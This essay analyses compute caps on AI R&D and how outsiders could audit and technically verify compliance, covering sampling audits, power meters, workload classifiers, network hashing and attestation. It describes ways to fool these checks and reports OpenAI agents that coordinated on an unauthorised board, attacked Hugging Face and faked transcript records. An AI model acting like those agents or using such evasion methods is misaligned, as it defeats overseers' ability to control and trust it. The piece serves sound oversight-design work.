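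A cap on all R&D compute looks like the safer choice while the dispute over the bottleneck is unresolved. It reduces both AI labour and experiments, so it works if either is the bottleneck. A cap on agents alone works well only if labour is scarce and the company can't make up for it with more experiments.

Experiments could settle some of this. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train faster, and measuring how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Researchers could also vary the amount of experiment compute. They could then replace the guessed exponents in the formulas above with measured ones, at least for small problems.

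### Efficiency gains

More efficient methods could let a company make dangerous progress while staying under a compute cap. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these included systems that set new performance benchmarks. Some models used considerably fewer operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that, according to a clarification by the company, the totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. A commenter there notes that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" of the models.

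A large company could still train a frontier model if a cap limited capabilities R&D to 15% of its compute. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could use 150,000 of them for this work. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 19 days. The cap would slow the company mainly by limiting the experiments that come before the run.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew a similar lesson in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that frontier progress tracks compute less closely than outsiders expect and that many recent gains came from algorithms. He added that progress may speed up as AI does more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs don't grow much. Rules should therefore also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. Both he and Kaplan still regard compute as essential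 to AI research.

Estimates of the efficiency gains vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts them at about sixfold a year. Epoch AI explains that estimates of this kind combine measured scores from many benchmarks into one capability scale, then use statistical inference to separate the improvement due to larger training runs from the improvement due to better software.

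Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gains more directly. They trained small models with each combination of the public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient, which is less than a doubling each year.

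That is far below sixfold, but Patel and Han left out reinforcement learning and the companies' secret methods. Their largest runs also used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26. Some improvements help much more in large runs. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a model design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many real improvements are like this, a cap that keeps training runs small would also reduce how much the company benefits from its discoveries.

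A percentage cap looks weak under the sixfold estimate. In the toy calculation, suppose total compute grows 2.5-fold a year and the research achieved per chip-hour grows sixfold a year. Research output then returns to its pre-cap level after about five months instead of 1.3 years. If the cap slows the efficiency gains to 55% of their former rate, the recovery takes seven or eight months.

The delay can last longer than that, because a company without a cap would also have used the better algorithms and would still be ahead. Efficiency gains make a given amount of compute more dangerous, which is a serious problem for any fixed threshold. For example, companies could do their research with models below SB 27's threshold of 10^25 operations. Under a percentage cap, efficiency gains mainly bring forward the date at which 15% of a company's chips is enough for an intelligence explosion.

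A cap could also push companies to find more efficient methods. If newer agents get better at choosing experiments, a company could learn more from each chip-hour. A cap would then work better alongside a long deployment lag, which would keep the company from using its newest models to choose experiments.

### Capability data that could show a cap was working

An audit can confirm that a company moved its chips away from research, but showing that progress slowed requires capability data. A natural measure is an index that combines many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the toy calculation is right, the index should rise about 45% more slowly than it would have without the cap.

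The index's growth rate has changed before without a cap, though. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the index has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when companies began to train reasoning models with much more reinforcement learning. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later. METR tentatively attributes this mostly to AI assistance, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the cause remains uncertain.

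*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a rival explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and progress in Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. If experts can't agree on why the rate of progress doubled, they would probably also disagree about why it halved, for example if a company ran out of easy improvements in the same month that a cap took effect.

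The effect would also take time to show up. Suppose models had been gaining 15 points a year on the index and gain about eight under the cap. After six months, the newest model would be between three and four points lower than expected. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro is about twice as wide as that difference, running from 151.5 to 158.4. The first models released under the cap would also use ideas developed before it, so evaluators would need access to unreleased models too.

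Comparing companies would give better evidence than a single trend. Under a 20% cap, a company that used 66% of its compute for research would have to cut deeply, while one that used 25% would have to change little. If the cap works, the first company should slow down much more. Officials could also tighten the cap in steps and check whether progress slows after each step.

Companies could also measure the efficiency gains themselves. Davidson suggests training a model with this year's algorithms and last year's amount of compute, then calculating how much compute last year's algorithms would have needed to match the result. In his example, which uses invented figures, the new algorithms use 10^25 operations and the old ones would have needed 2.5×10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. If a cap works, this gain should shrink from one year to the next. The test excludes the effect of larger training runs,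 so it measures what the research achieved more closely than a capability index does.

No measure of AI progress is reliable enough alone. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as in the previous few years, without a similar acceleration in capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that benchmarks are becoming less informative and that the skills relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic proposes tracking finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and the share of development work that AI does.

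All of these comparisons need a baseline from before the cap. Companies could reconstruct some of it later by retraining models with old algorithms, but that would use research compute when they had the least to spare.

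## Audit design: how outsiders would check a company's figures

A capability index might show months later that research had slowed. Rivals and officials need trustworthy compute figures to find out within weeks whether a company is keeping to its cap. Larsen and Dean designed VCAD to provide these figures.

Suppose a company has the equivalent of 100,000 H100s and divides them as in Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has slowed down. It reports that 20% of its compute goes to capabilities R&D, 11% goes to other R&D, 7% is idle, and the rest runs customers' requests and misuse classifiers.

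### What the company would publish

Every two weeks, the company would publish these shares along with:

- an overview of how it made the estimate and how the auditor checked it
- the ratios it used to convert different chips into a common unit
- possible mistakes, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and an estimated error rate
- descriptions of about 30 non-capabilities projects, which the proposal would select at random in proportion to their compute

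The error estimate matters as much as the reported figure, because a figure of 20% is reassuring if the true share could be 21%, but not if it could be 30%.

Lifland says the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see was used as the company claims and that the company isn't using compute the auditor can't see. Mislabelled work would defeat the first check, while missing chips or unreported compute rented elsewhere would defeat the second.

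### Matching the log to the chips

The auditor can start by checking the workload log against the company's capacity. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours. Suppose the logged workloads and the idle time the auditor can confirm add up to 32.9 million. The missing 0.7 million chip-hours are about 2% of the total, or roughly 2,100 chips running for the whole two weeks. If they all went to capabilities research, its true share would be about 22% instead of 20%. The auditor should include any gap the company can't explain in the published list of discrepancies.

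This kind of comparison is called *compute accounting*. It is harder to do in operations than in chip-hours, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that a company declares as 10^25 operations might really have taken 1.5×10^25, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

The auditor also needs evidence for the capacity figure, such as purchase records, delivery records and a count of machines in the data centres. It can then pick a chip and an hour at random and ask which log entry covers them. If the auditor does this 100 times and finds a valid entry every time, it can be 95% confident that less than 3% of the chip-hours in its inventory are missing from the log. Idle time needs separate evidence, such as maintenance records, because there is no job to inspect.

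None of this covers chips missing from the inventory. To find missing rented chips, the auditor could compare the company's list with the cloud providers' records. Avellar and Grunewald, who designed their audits for export controls, would have providers submit each customer's total compute twice a year, with supporting billing and usage records. A company that reports fortnightly would publish about 13 disclosures between provider reports, so a compute cap would need more frequent provider data. Larsen and Dean consider outside compute one of the most worrying sources of error, and recommend that each disclosure state that the company isn't using outside compute to get around the limit.

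Interviews can help auditors find the compute a company uses and classify what it is used for. Finance staff know which cloud bills the company pays, and the engineers who schedule jobs know which clusters are busy. Researchers can explain what a project is for and who will use the results, which a log entry may not show. An auditor learns more by asking the researchers before they see how the company has labelled the project.

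### Sampling 30 projects

An auditor can sample projects in proportion to compute by picking chip-hours at random and looking up which project used each one. A project that used a tenth of the compute has about a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws. If the auditor chose 30 of 200 projects with equal probability, that project would have only a 15% chance of being included.

If the company has mislabelled a fraction *m* of the compute it reports as non-capabilities work, the chance that *n* draws include some of it is:

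1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*

For *m* = 5% and *n* = 30, this gives 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. The table shows other cases.

| Share of the compute that is mislabelled | 30 draws | 90 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | 60% |
| 5% | 79% | 99% |
| 10% | 96% | Over 99% |

These percentages are shares of the non-capabilities work, so they can be very small shares of the company's total compute. If the auditor samples only from the 11% that went to other R&D, a 5% error there is about half a percentage point of all compute. A sample of 30 is therefore quite likely to include some mislabelled work even when the error is fairly small relative to the total. With fortnightly disclosures, the auditor would make 780 draws a year, which would almost certainly include some mislabelled work even if it made up only 1% of the compute being sampled all year.

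The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the company can't change its labels after seeing what was drawn. The auditor should therefore draw the sample itself, from a log the company can no longer edit.

### Recognising a mislabelled project

Sampling a mislabelled project doesn't help if the auditor accepts the label. As with the ambiguous evaluation job described earlier, the auditor may not be able to tell from the log what the project was for, and may need to understand how its results could improve a later model.

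If 5% of the compute is mislabelled, an auditor who recognises every mislabelled project it draws has a 79% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30. The chance falls to 53% if the auditor recognises only half of them, and to 26% if it recognises only a fifth. Taking 90 samples would raise these last two chances to 90% and 60%, provided the auditor's mistakes are independent of one another. They may not be, because if one misleading description covers a whole family of projects, an auditor who believes it once will probably believe it in every sample.

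False alarms are also a problem. If an auditor wrongly flags 5% of honest projects, 79% of an honest company's disclosures will contain at least one false alarm. Officials should therefore treat a flag as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation.

An auditor would almost certainly use AI to read so much material, which raises the question in the title of Hall and Thompson (2026), *How reliably can AI audit AI?* Their example is METR's investigation of the July break-out at OpenAI, in which agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' transcripts. Auditors could check an AI reviewer by giving it projects whose correct labels they already know, and by having a model from another developer repeat some of the work. AI reviewers do have one advantage in keeping secrets. The AI Futures Project notes that an auditor can shut down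 a copy of a model and wipe its memory after it has read confidential material.

### The 6% error estimate

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would pressure companies to misreport. Their diagram of the disclosure process marks seven points of attack, most of them where the company logs its jobs.

The VCAD proposal, published in November 2026, estimates that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. No company appears to have gone through a full VCAD audit since. Officials can use the estimate as a target to test, but it isn't a measured error rate like those auditors can calculate after checking many reports.

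The effect of a 6% error depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means six percentage points of all compute, a company that reports 20% for capabilities R&D could really be using 26%. By the square-root rule from the earlier projections, its research would be about 14% faster than the cap was meant to allow. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 21.2%, and research would be only about 3% faster. An error of six percentage points would be much more serious under a very tight cap, because a company that reported 5% could be using 11%, more than twice its allowance.

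If all six percentage points came from mislabelled R&D, more than half of the 11% that the company reports as other R&D would be capabilities work. A sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of it, but reviewers would still have to recognise it. For an error this large, better-trained reviewers with access to the code would therefore probably help more than a larger sample.

A company could test the 6% estimate by having a separate team plant incorrect entries in a copy of its log, without telling the auditor which ones, and measuring how much of the false compute the audit finds. Repeating the test with different kinds of errors would show which kinds the estimate covers. However, planted errors might be easier to find than errors a company had a real reason to hide.

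### What an embedded auditor sees

An embedded auditor is an outside examiner who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. The AI Futures Project lists several levels of access, and the last column of the table below shows what each would let an auditor learn about compute.

| Level of access | What the auditor can use | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public information | Published disclosures | Whether the figures fit together and match outside estimates |
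| Questions and tests | The company's answers and benchmark results | The claims that the company agrees to answer questions about |
| Employee-level access | Internal systems | Whether log entries match the code and documents behind them |
| Embedding | Internal systems and regular contact with staff | How people actually use the systems and describe their work |
| Direct measurement | Evidence from the data centre, such as its network traffic | Whether the chips' activity matches the log |

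Direct measurement can raise privacy problems for customers, but technical methods may be able to reduce them. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors with government enforcement should be enough for a domestic cap.

An embedded auditor may need to read source code, dataset descriptions, internal messages and the full workload log. Most of this would stay confidential, and the public would receive only the fortnightly disclosure. The projects sampled in that disclosure are supposed to be non-capabilities work, so their descriptions should reveal less about the company's best training methods than descriptions of capabilities projects would.

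Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but not essential for checking a company's figures. An auditor could report only to a regulator, for example. That would protect more secrets but make it harder for a company that slowed down voluntarily to convince its rivals to follow. Larsen and Dean hope that disclosures the public and competitors can trust will start a "race to the top".

Companies resist giving outsiders access because even sending questions to a model can reveal secrets. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that outsiders can use the answers to infer how the model works or to train another model to copy its abilities. They trained small neural networks to do three auditing tasks to test whether auditors could make up for limited access with more data or computing power.

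Additional data and computing power helped the auditors more than access to the model's internals when they estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. Access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real response with its response to a different input. For detecting lies by large language models, access to the internal layer nearest the output was crucial, but access to deeper layers added little and didn't always help with new kinds of lies.

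The substituted responses seem most comparable to a compute audit, because the auditor has to decide whether the company's evidence is genuine. They suggest that a longer log may be a poor substitute for access to the systems that produced it. This is only an analogy, since Goyal and colleagues studied access to models, not data centres.

### METR's access to AI companies

METR has come closest to doing this kind of work, although none of the engagements below was an audit of a compute disclosure. In one pilot, it assessed the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, the companies provided non-public information and technical access to their models. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report covering all four. A compute auditor could likewise give the details to the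 company and publish the main findings.

METR's investigation at OpenAI shows how much the terms of access matter. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They agreed in advance to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans to fix the problems.

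With this access, the team reconstructed much of what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR couldn't determine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, because that question was also outside the agreed scope.

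The investigators couldn't retrieve data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request it. They first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, which overlapped with the first. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the team chose 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

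An auditor of compute could do the same with chips and log entries. The test works because it compares two records, and it is strongest when someone other than the company chooses which items to check and controls at least one of the records.

The investigation also found that the agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained fake records of the agents' actions, although all the successful fakes it found were small and obvious tests. As agents do more AI research, a company could publish a false compute report without any employee intending it, and an audit of people could easily miss this. The workload log should therefore come from systems that research agents can't edit.

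OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR said that OpenAI had made no redactions important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI's own 37-page report covered what happened before and after the attack. METR didn't check that account, so readers have to rely on OpenAI for much of the story.

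According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*, Anthropic has since given six METR researchers employee-level access, with no company veto over what they publish. That is a considerable improvement, but the right to publish a conclusion may not include the right to publish the evidence for it. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence from METR's October assessment.

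By November, OpenAI also had what *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls "somewhat embedded evaluators." A cap would require companies to give auditors access on the same terms, because an auditor with full access at one company and only a list of agreed questions at another couldn't compare their figures fairly.

Auditors would also have difficulty keeping up with frequent disclosures. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, in which time a company reporting every two weeks could publish five disclosures. Auditors could do one long review of the logging system, then make smaller checks every two weeks and repeat the full review whenever the company changes the system substantially.

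### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees may know about work that is missing from the log. The minimal option that the AI Futures Project considered relies on whistleblowers and harsh penalties. It would be much less intrusive than putting an auditor in every company, and it could reveal a secret project that an auditor had no reason to look for.

Whistleblowing works best when many people know about the violation. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that someone comes forward is 79% with 30 people but only 23% with five. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a report is still more likely when more people know. Automating AI R&D reduces the number of people who need to know what a project is doing, and AI agents might not report a violation. Whistleblowing would therefore become less reliable as AI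 research, which the cap is meant to slow, becomes more automated.

Larsen and Dean expect the prospect of liability to encourage a great deal of internal checking before publication, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure they weren't making false statements. Larsen and Dean would initially have companies include the disclosure in the safety framework they publish under SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, then move it as soon as possible to somewhere with stronger liability, such as financial disclosures or reports that a regulation directly requires.

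The duty to report has to be broad enough to cover the relevant failures. Goyal and colleagues point out that the OpenAI break-out didn't trigger SB 53's mandatory incident reporting, because the law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. A compute rule could avoid a similar gap by requiring a report every two weeks, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

How large the penalty must be also depends on how often audits catch false reports. If they catch half, the penalty has to be more than twice what the company gains by misreporting, at least for a company that weighs only the money. Liability also does little about false reports that the company's leaders don't know are false. Larsen and Dean still worry about deception by executives and about projects that employees hide from their leaders.

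### Keeping the auditor independent

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. If an auditor needed that much for every fortnightly disclosure, it would cost about $10 million a year per company. A large AI company could easily pay that, but a nonprofit probably couldn't. Officials could collect the money from all the companies and distribute it to auditors, so that no auditor depended on the company it was checking.

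Auditors can face pressure over access as well as money. METR says it relies on good working relationships with AI companies and knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

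Governments could also control who is allowed to audit AI companies. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California passed SB 813 to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. The AI Futures Project compares this kind of certification to the approval of organisations that inspect ships or accredit colleges. It also suggests using a government agency or representatives of rival companies as auditors. Rivals would have the expertise and a strong motive to find violations, but they are also the people a company most wants to keep its methods from.

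*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends oversight of auditors, clear liability rules and rapid growth in the number of qualified auditors. It also proposes standard levels of assurance, so that readers can tell what a particular audit can establish. These levels would be useful for compute disclosures, because "independently verified" could mean anything from a review of the company's spreadsheet to months of work inside its data centres.

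Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger group of outside auditors who are more independent but see less. A cap could use both, with an embedded team checking each disclosure and an outside auditor, chosen by officials, repeating a random part of that work several times a year. The outside auditor would need access only to the records for that part, and its results would show how often the embedded team had missed something.

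## Technical verification: proving compliance while keeping secrets

An outside auditor who repeats part of an embedded team's work still reads confidential records. A company might accept that from a few vetted people, but probably not from a competitor or a foreign government. Technical verification would let outsiders check a claim about a company's computing without seeing the data behind it.

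A company wants to keep its model weights, code, architectures, research plans and customers' conversations secret. A verifier checking a compute cap only needs to know how much computing the company did and how much of it was capabilities R&D. If there is also a deployment lag, they need to know which model did the research. The verifier could check both rules with a few numbers and a yes-or-no answer.

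According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a verifier has to confirm that declared work was what the company said it was, and that nobody did undeclared work, either on known chips or in hidden data centres. The analysis covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Automated research consists largely of smaller jobs, which most of the methods below handle less well.

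### Compute accounting with a power meter

Compute accounting can start from the company's log, but a power meter would provide evidence that the company can't edit. The verifier installs the meter on the data centre's supply, works out how much energy the declared jobs should need, and checks whether the data centre used more. A meter that takes infrequent readings reveals little about the work. Both sides have to trust the meter, and the verifier also has to know that the declared jobs ran.

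The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the total as:

energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (hidden operations × energy for each) + overhead

In measurements on an Nvidia A100, a 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip multiplied. Zeros took the least energy. A cheater could run the declared work on numbers that take little energy, while the verifier has to allow for numbers that take more. That leaves up to 1.09 picojoules per declared operation, enough for two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

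Hidden work also needs free time on the chip. With both limits included, the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the worst case. (The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit operations run faster than the declared 16-bit ones.) This is a theoretical upper bound, but Kimpson and his co-authors also carried out an attack that hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity while using the same energy as an honest run.

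The worst case falls to 0.34 if the verifier re-runs the declared work at the same clock speed. It falls to 0.071 if the hidden work must also resemble a real language model's calculations, and to 0.059 with a tighter estimate of the overhead. The last figure is close to the 6% error hoped for in the VCAD proposal, but it requires all of these conditions at once. Nobody yet has a deployable way to check a chip's clock speed from outside, and without one the worst case stays near 1. If the single-chip results carried over to whole data centres, which Kimpson and colleagues haven't shown, a company could hide more research from a power meter than a 15% cap would let it do openly.

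### Recognising training by its power use

Power use can also indicate what kind of work a chip is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, on models absent from its training data. It can recognize training mainly by the brief dip in power each time the chip updates the model's weights.

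They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. The most successful trained only a small add-on to the model and scattered the updates among ordinary inference. A classifier trained on the other three disguises caught this one 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looks for the dip raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a method that uses measurements from the chip's own software instead of an extra probe. Gargiulo and Kulp report that this method averaged 98.2% accuracy across twenty kinds of disguise, but only 42.6% on the hardest. A company could also falsify the readings, since it controls the software. An outside probe avoids that problem but could expose the company's secrets, because researchers have used physical signals like these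 to recover a model's architecture and weights. The company would therefore want a sealed device that releases only the classification.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more pessimistic about such classifiers, and suggests that a company could fool many of them by training about 20% more slowly. The disguises tried on the H200 slowed training by more than that, but four attempts on one chip are too few to show what a determined company could do. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also uses an H200, comparing declared work with the current the chip draws.

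A single power meter for the whole building would be less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this pattern and built a detector that follows the rhythm as it drifts. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it found at least 96% of undisguised runs. The most effective disguise varied the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same loss by 93% to 267%.

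The results come from simulated data in which one job takes 90% of the AI chips' peak power. In the version that should not set off the alarm, this job is inference, but four small training runs also run in the background. The detector therefore has to ignore small training runs, the kind that automated research uses most.

### Hashing the traffic and re-running a sample

A verifier could instead check the work itself. Two connected proposals, a network device from Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and a wider plan from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, combine into these steps:

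1. A device on the data centre's cables computes a hash of everything that enters or leaves.
2. The verifier receives the hashes, while the company keeps the data.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the company feeds the matching data into a closed facility. Altered data would no longer match its hash.
4. Computers in the facility repeat the calculation and check that it gives the recorded output.
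5. They check the work against the rules and release only a verdict.

A glass splitter in the outgoing cable gives the company a copy of whatever the verifier receives, so the company can confirm that the verifier gets only hashes. The device also rewrites network fields and changes the timing of messages, because either could otherwise carry a hidden signal. The company doesn't have to trust the verifier's chips, but both sides have to inspect the cables and guard the building.

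A verifier who checks about 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. For a compute cap, the verifier should make each record's chance of being chosen proportional to its chip-hours, as a VCAD audit does with projects.

The network device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device covers only traffic that crosses the data centre's boundary. This would make smuggling out a new model hard, but a research agent could still run experiments inside for weeks and send out a paragraph about what worked. Recording the traffic between chips would reveal more, but there is far more of it, and the extra equipment could slow the chips down.

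Limiting this internal traffic is simpler. A large training run needs chips to exchange data constantly, so slow connections between small groups of chips would prevent such a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests enforcing the limit with networking equipment, inspections and cameras, and describes this as one of the most effective options if countries need verification soon. The limit would not stop experiments that fit within one group.

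Re-running depends on getting the same answer twice. Chips round off after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If small differences are normal, a cheater can blame rounding for a false record. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs matched exactly when the chip type, software and number of requests processed together were the same, except in a few routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order. The company would have to log one extra number for each pass through the model. An earlier method forced the results to match but reduced the chips' output by about 20%.

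Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the calculations of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the chips' for a complete pass through a model with four billion parameters. This lets a verifier check a company's calculations without owning the same hardware, though reproducing those of a frontier model would take much more computing.

Checking training takes longer, because each step depends on the one before. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the company saves hashes of the model's state along the way. Secure hardware then loads one saved state, repeats a block of steps, and accepts the result if it falls within a set tolerance. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the whole run, but the company has to store a lot of data.

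*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by Amodo, an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes its results, including failures. These pilots should provide better evidence than the designs do, but a rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, but nobody has built one at full size.

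### Signed reports and chips with built-in guarantees

Some AI chips can already produce evidence of what they run, through hardware attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in the chip. When a job starts, the secure part of the system hashes the software and model it loads and signs a report with the key. An outsider can then check the signature and compare the hash with an approved list without seeing the weights.

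*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft cloud service that works this way for inference. The service's public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the standing instructions the model receives. A company under a deployment lag could use the same method to prove that its research agents run on a model old enough to be allowed. One similar claim that Amodo wants to make provable is that the model serving internal AI R&D is a specific one that has passed certain tests.

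This is the most mature way to prove which model ran. It requires trust in the manufacturer and everyone in its supply chain, and it covers only the chips that report. A chip's report identifies the model but not its task.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEGs, which would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, open-source "guarantee processor". All data to and from the chip would pass through this processor. Processors on many chips could combine their records to prove, for example, that a training run used less than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. Opening the case would erase the secret keys and could even destroy the chip.

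The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It might block jobs that lack a valid licence, or stop the chip if the owner skipped a required quarterly update. For a compute cap, it could keep a running total for each type of work and block research once the company had used up its allowance, though someone would still have to identify which jobs were research.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the design is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security or on the complexity of the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the design was still at an early stage in April 2026. Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* that any new feature inside AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's supply. Separate devices, such as network taps, might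 take only several months of focused work. Only separate devices and features already in existing chips could be ready for a cap starting in 2027.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. To prove which model gave an answer, a company publishes a hash-like commitment that fixes the weights. It then runs the model and builds a proof that the committed weights and this input produced the output. Anyone can check the proof, trusting only the mathematics and the checking software.

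A proof takes much longer to produce than to check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds of proving for each step of a small training job. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about two days, while a single check covering all of them takes about an eighth of a second. The method covers only training that adjusts a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged, which makes the proofs much easier to produce.

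*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reduces the work of proving by certifying the outcome of training instead of every step. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds to make and under half a second to check, though the tests used synthetic inputs. For inference, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. It replaces part of the mathematical proof with an assumption that the internal calculations of different models differ statistically.

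Special hardware could make proofs faster, but hardly anyone has tested it on AI. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviewed twenty designs for such hardware and found AI results for only three, all on convolutional networks, an older type of model used mostly for images.

Even a faster proof wouldn't be enough to enforce a compute cap, because it can show that the company did a particular calculation but not that it did nothing else. Kimpson and colleagues also point to work in which a "hollow" model passed proofs of inference using little computation. A company could then declare a large amount of computing for customers, do only a little of it, and use the remaining chips for research. Proofs would therefore have to be combined with an independent count of the chips and their running time.

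### Many small jobs

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, by Scher (2026), examines how countries could check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. It cites an estimate that about half the innovations behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less than the equivalent of eight H100s to develop, or about 10^21 operations. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s could do that many operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

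A cap is easier to check than a ban in this respect. An experiment on eight chips uses less than 0.01% of the chips at a company with 100,000, so missing one hardly affects the total. But the verifier has to make sure thousands of missed small jobs don't add up to a large error. Scher also notes that many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to use so many chips that the work is likely to be noticed.

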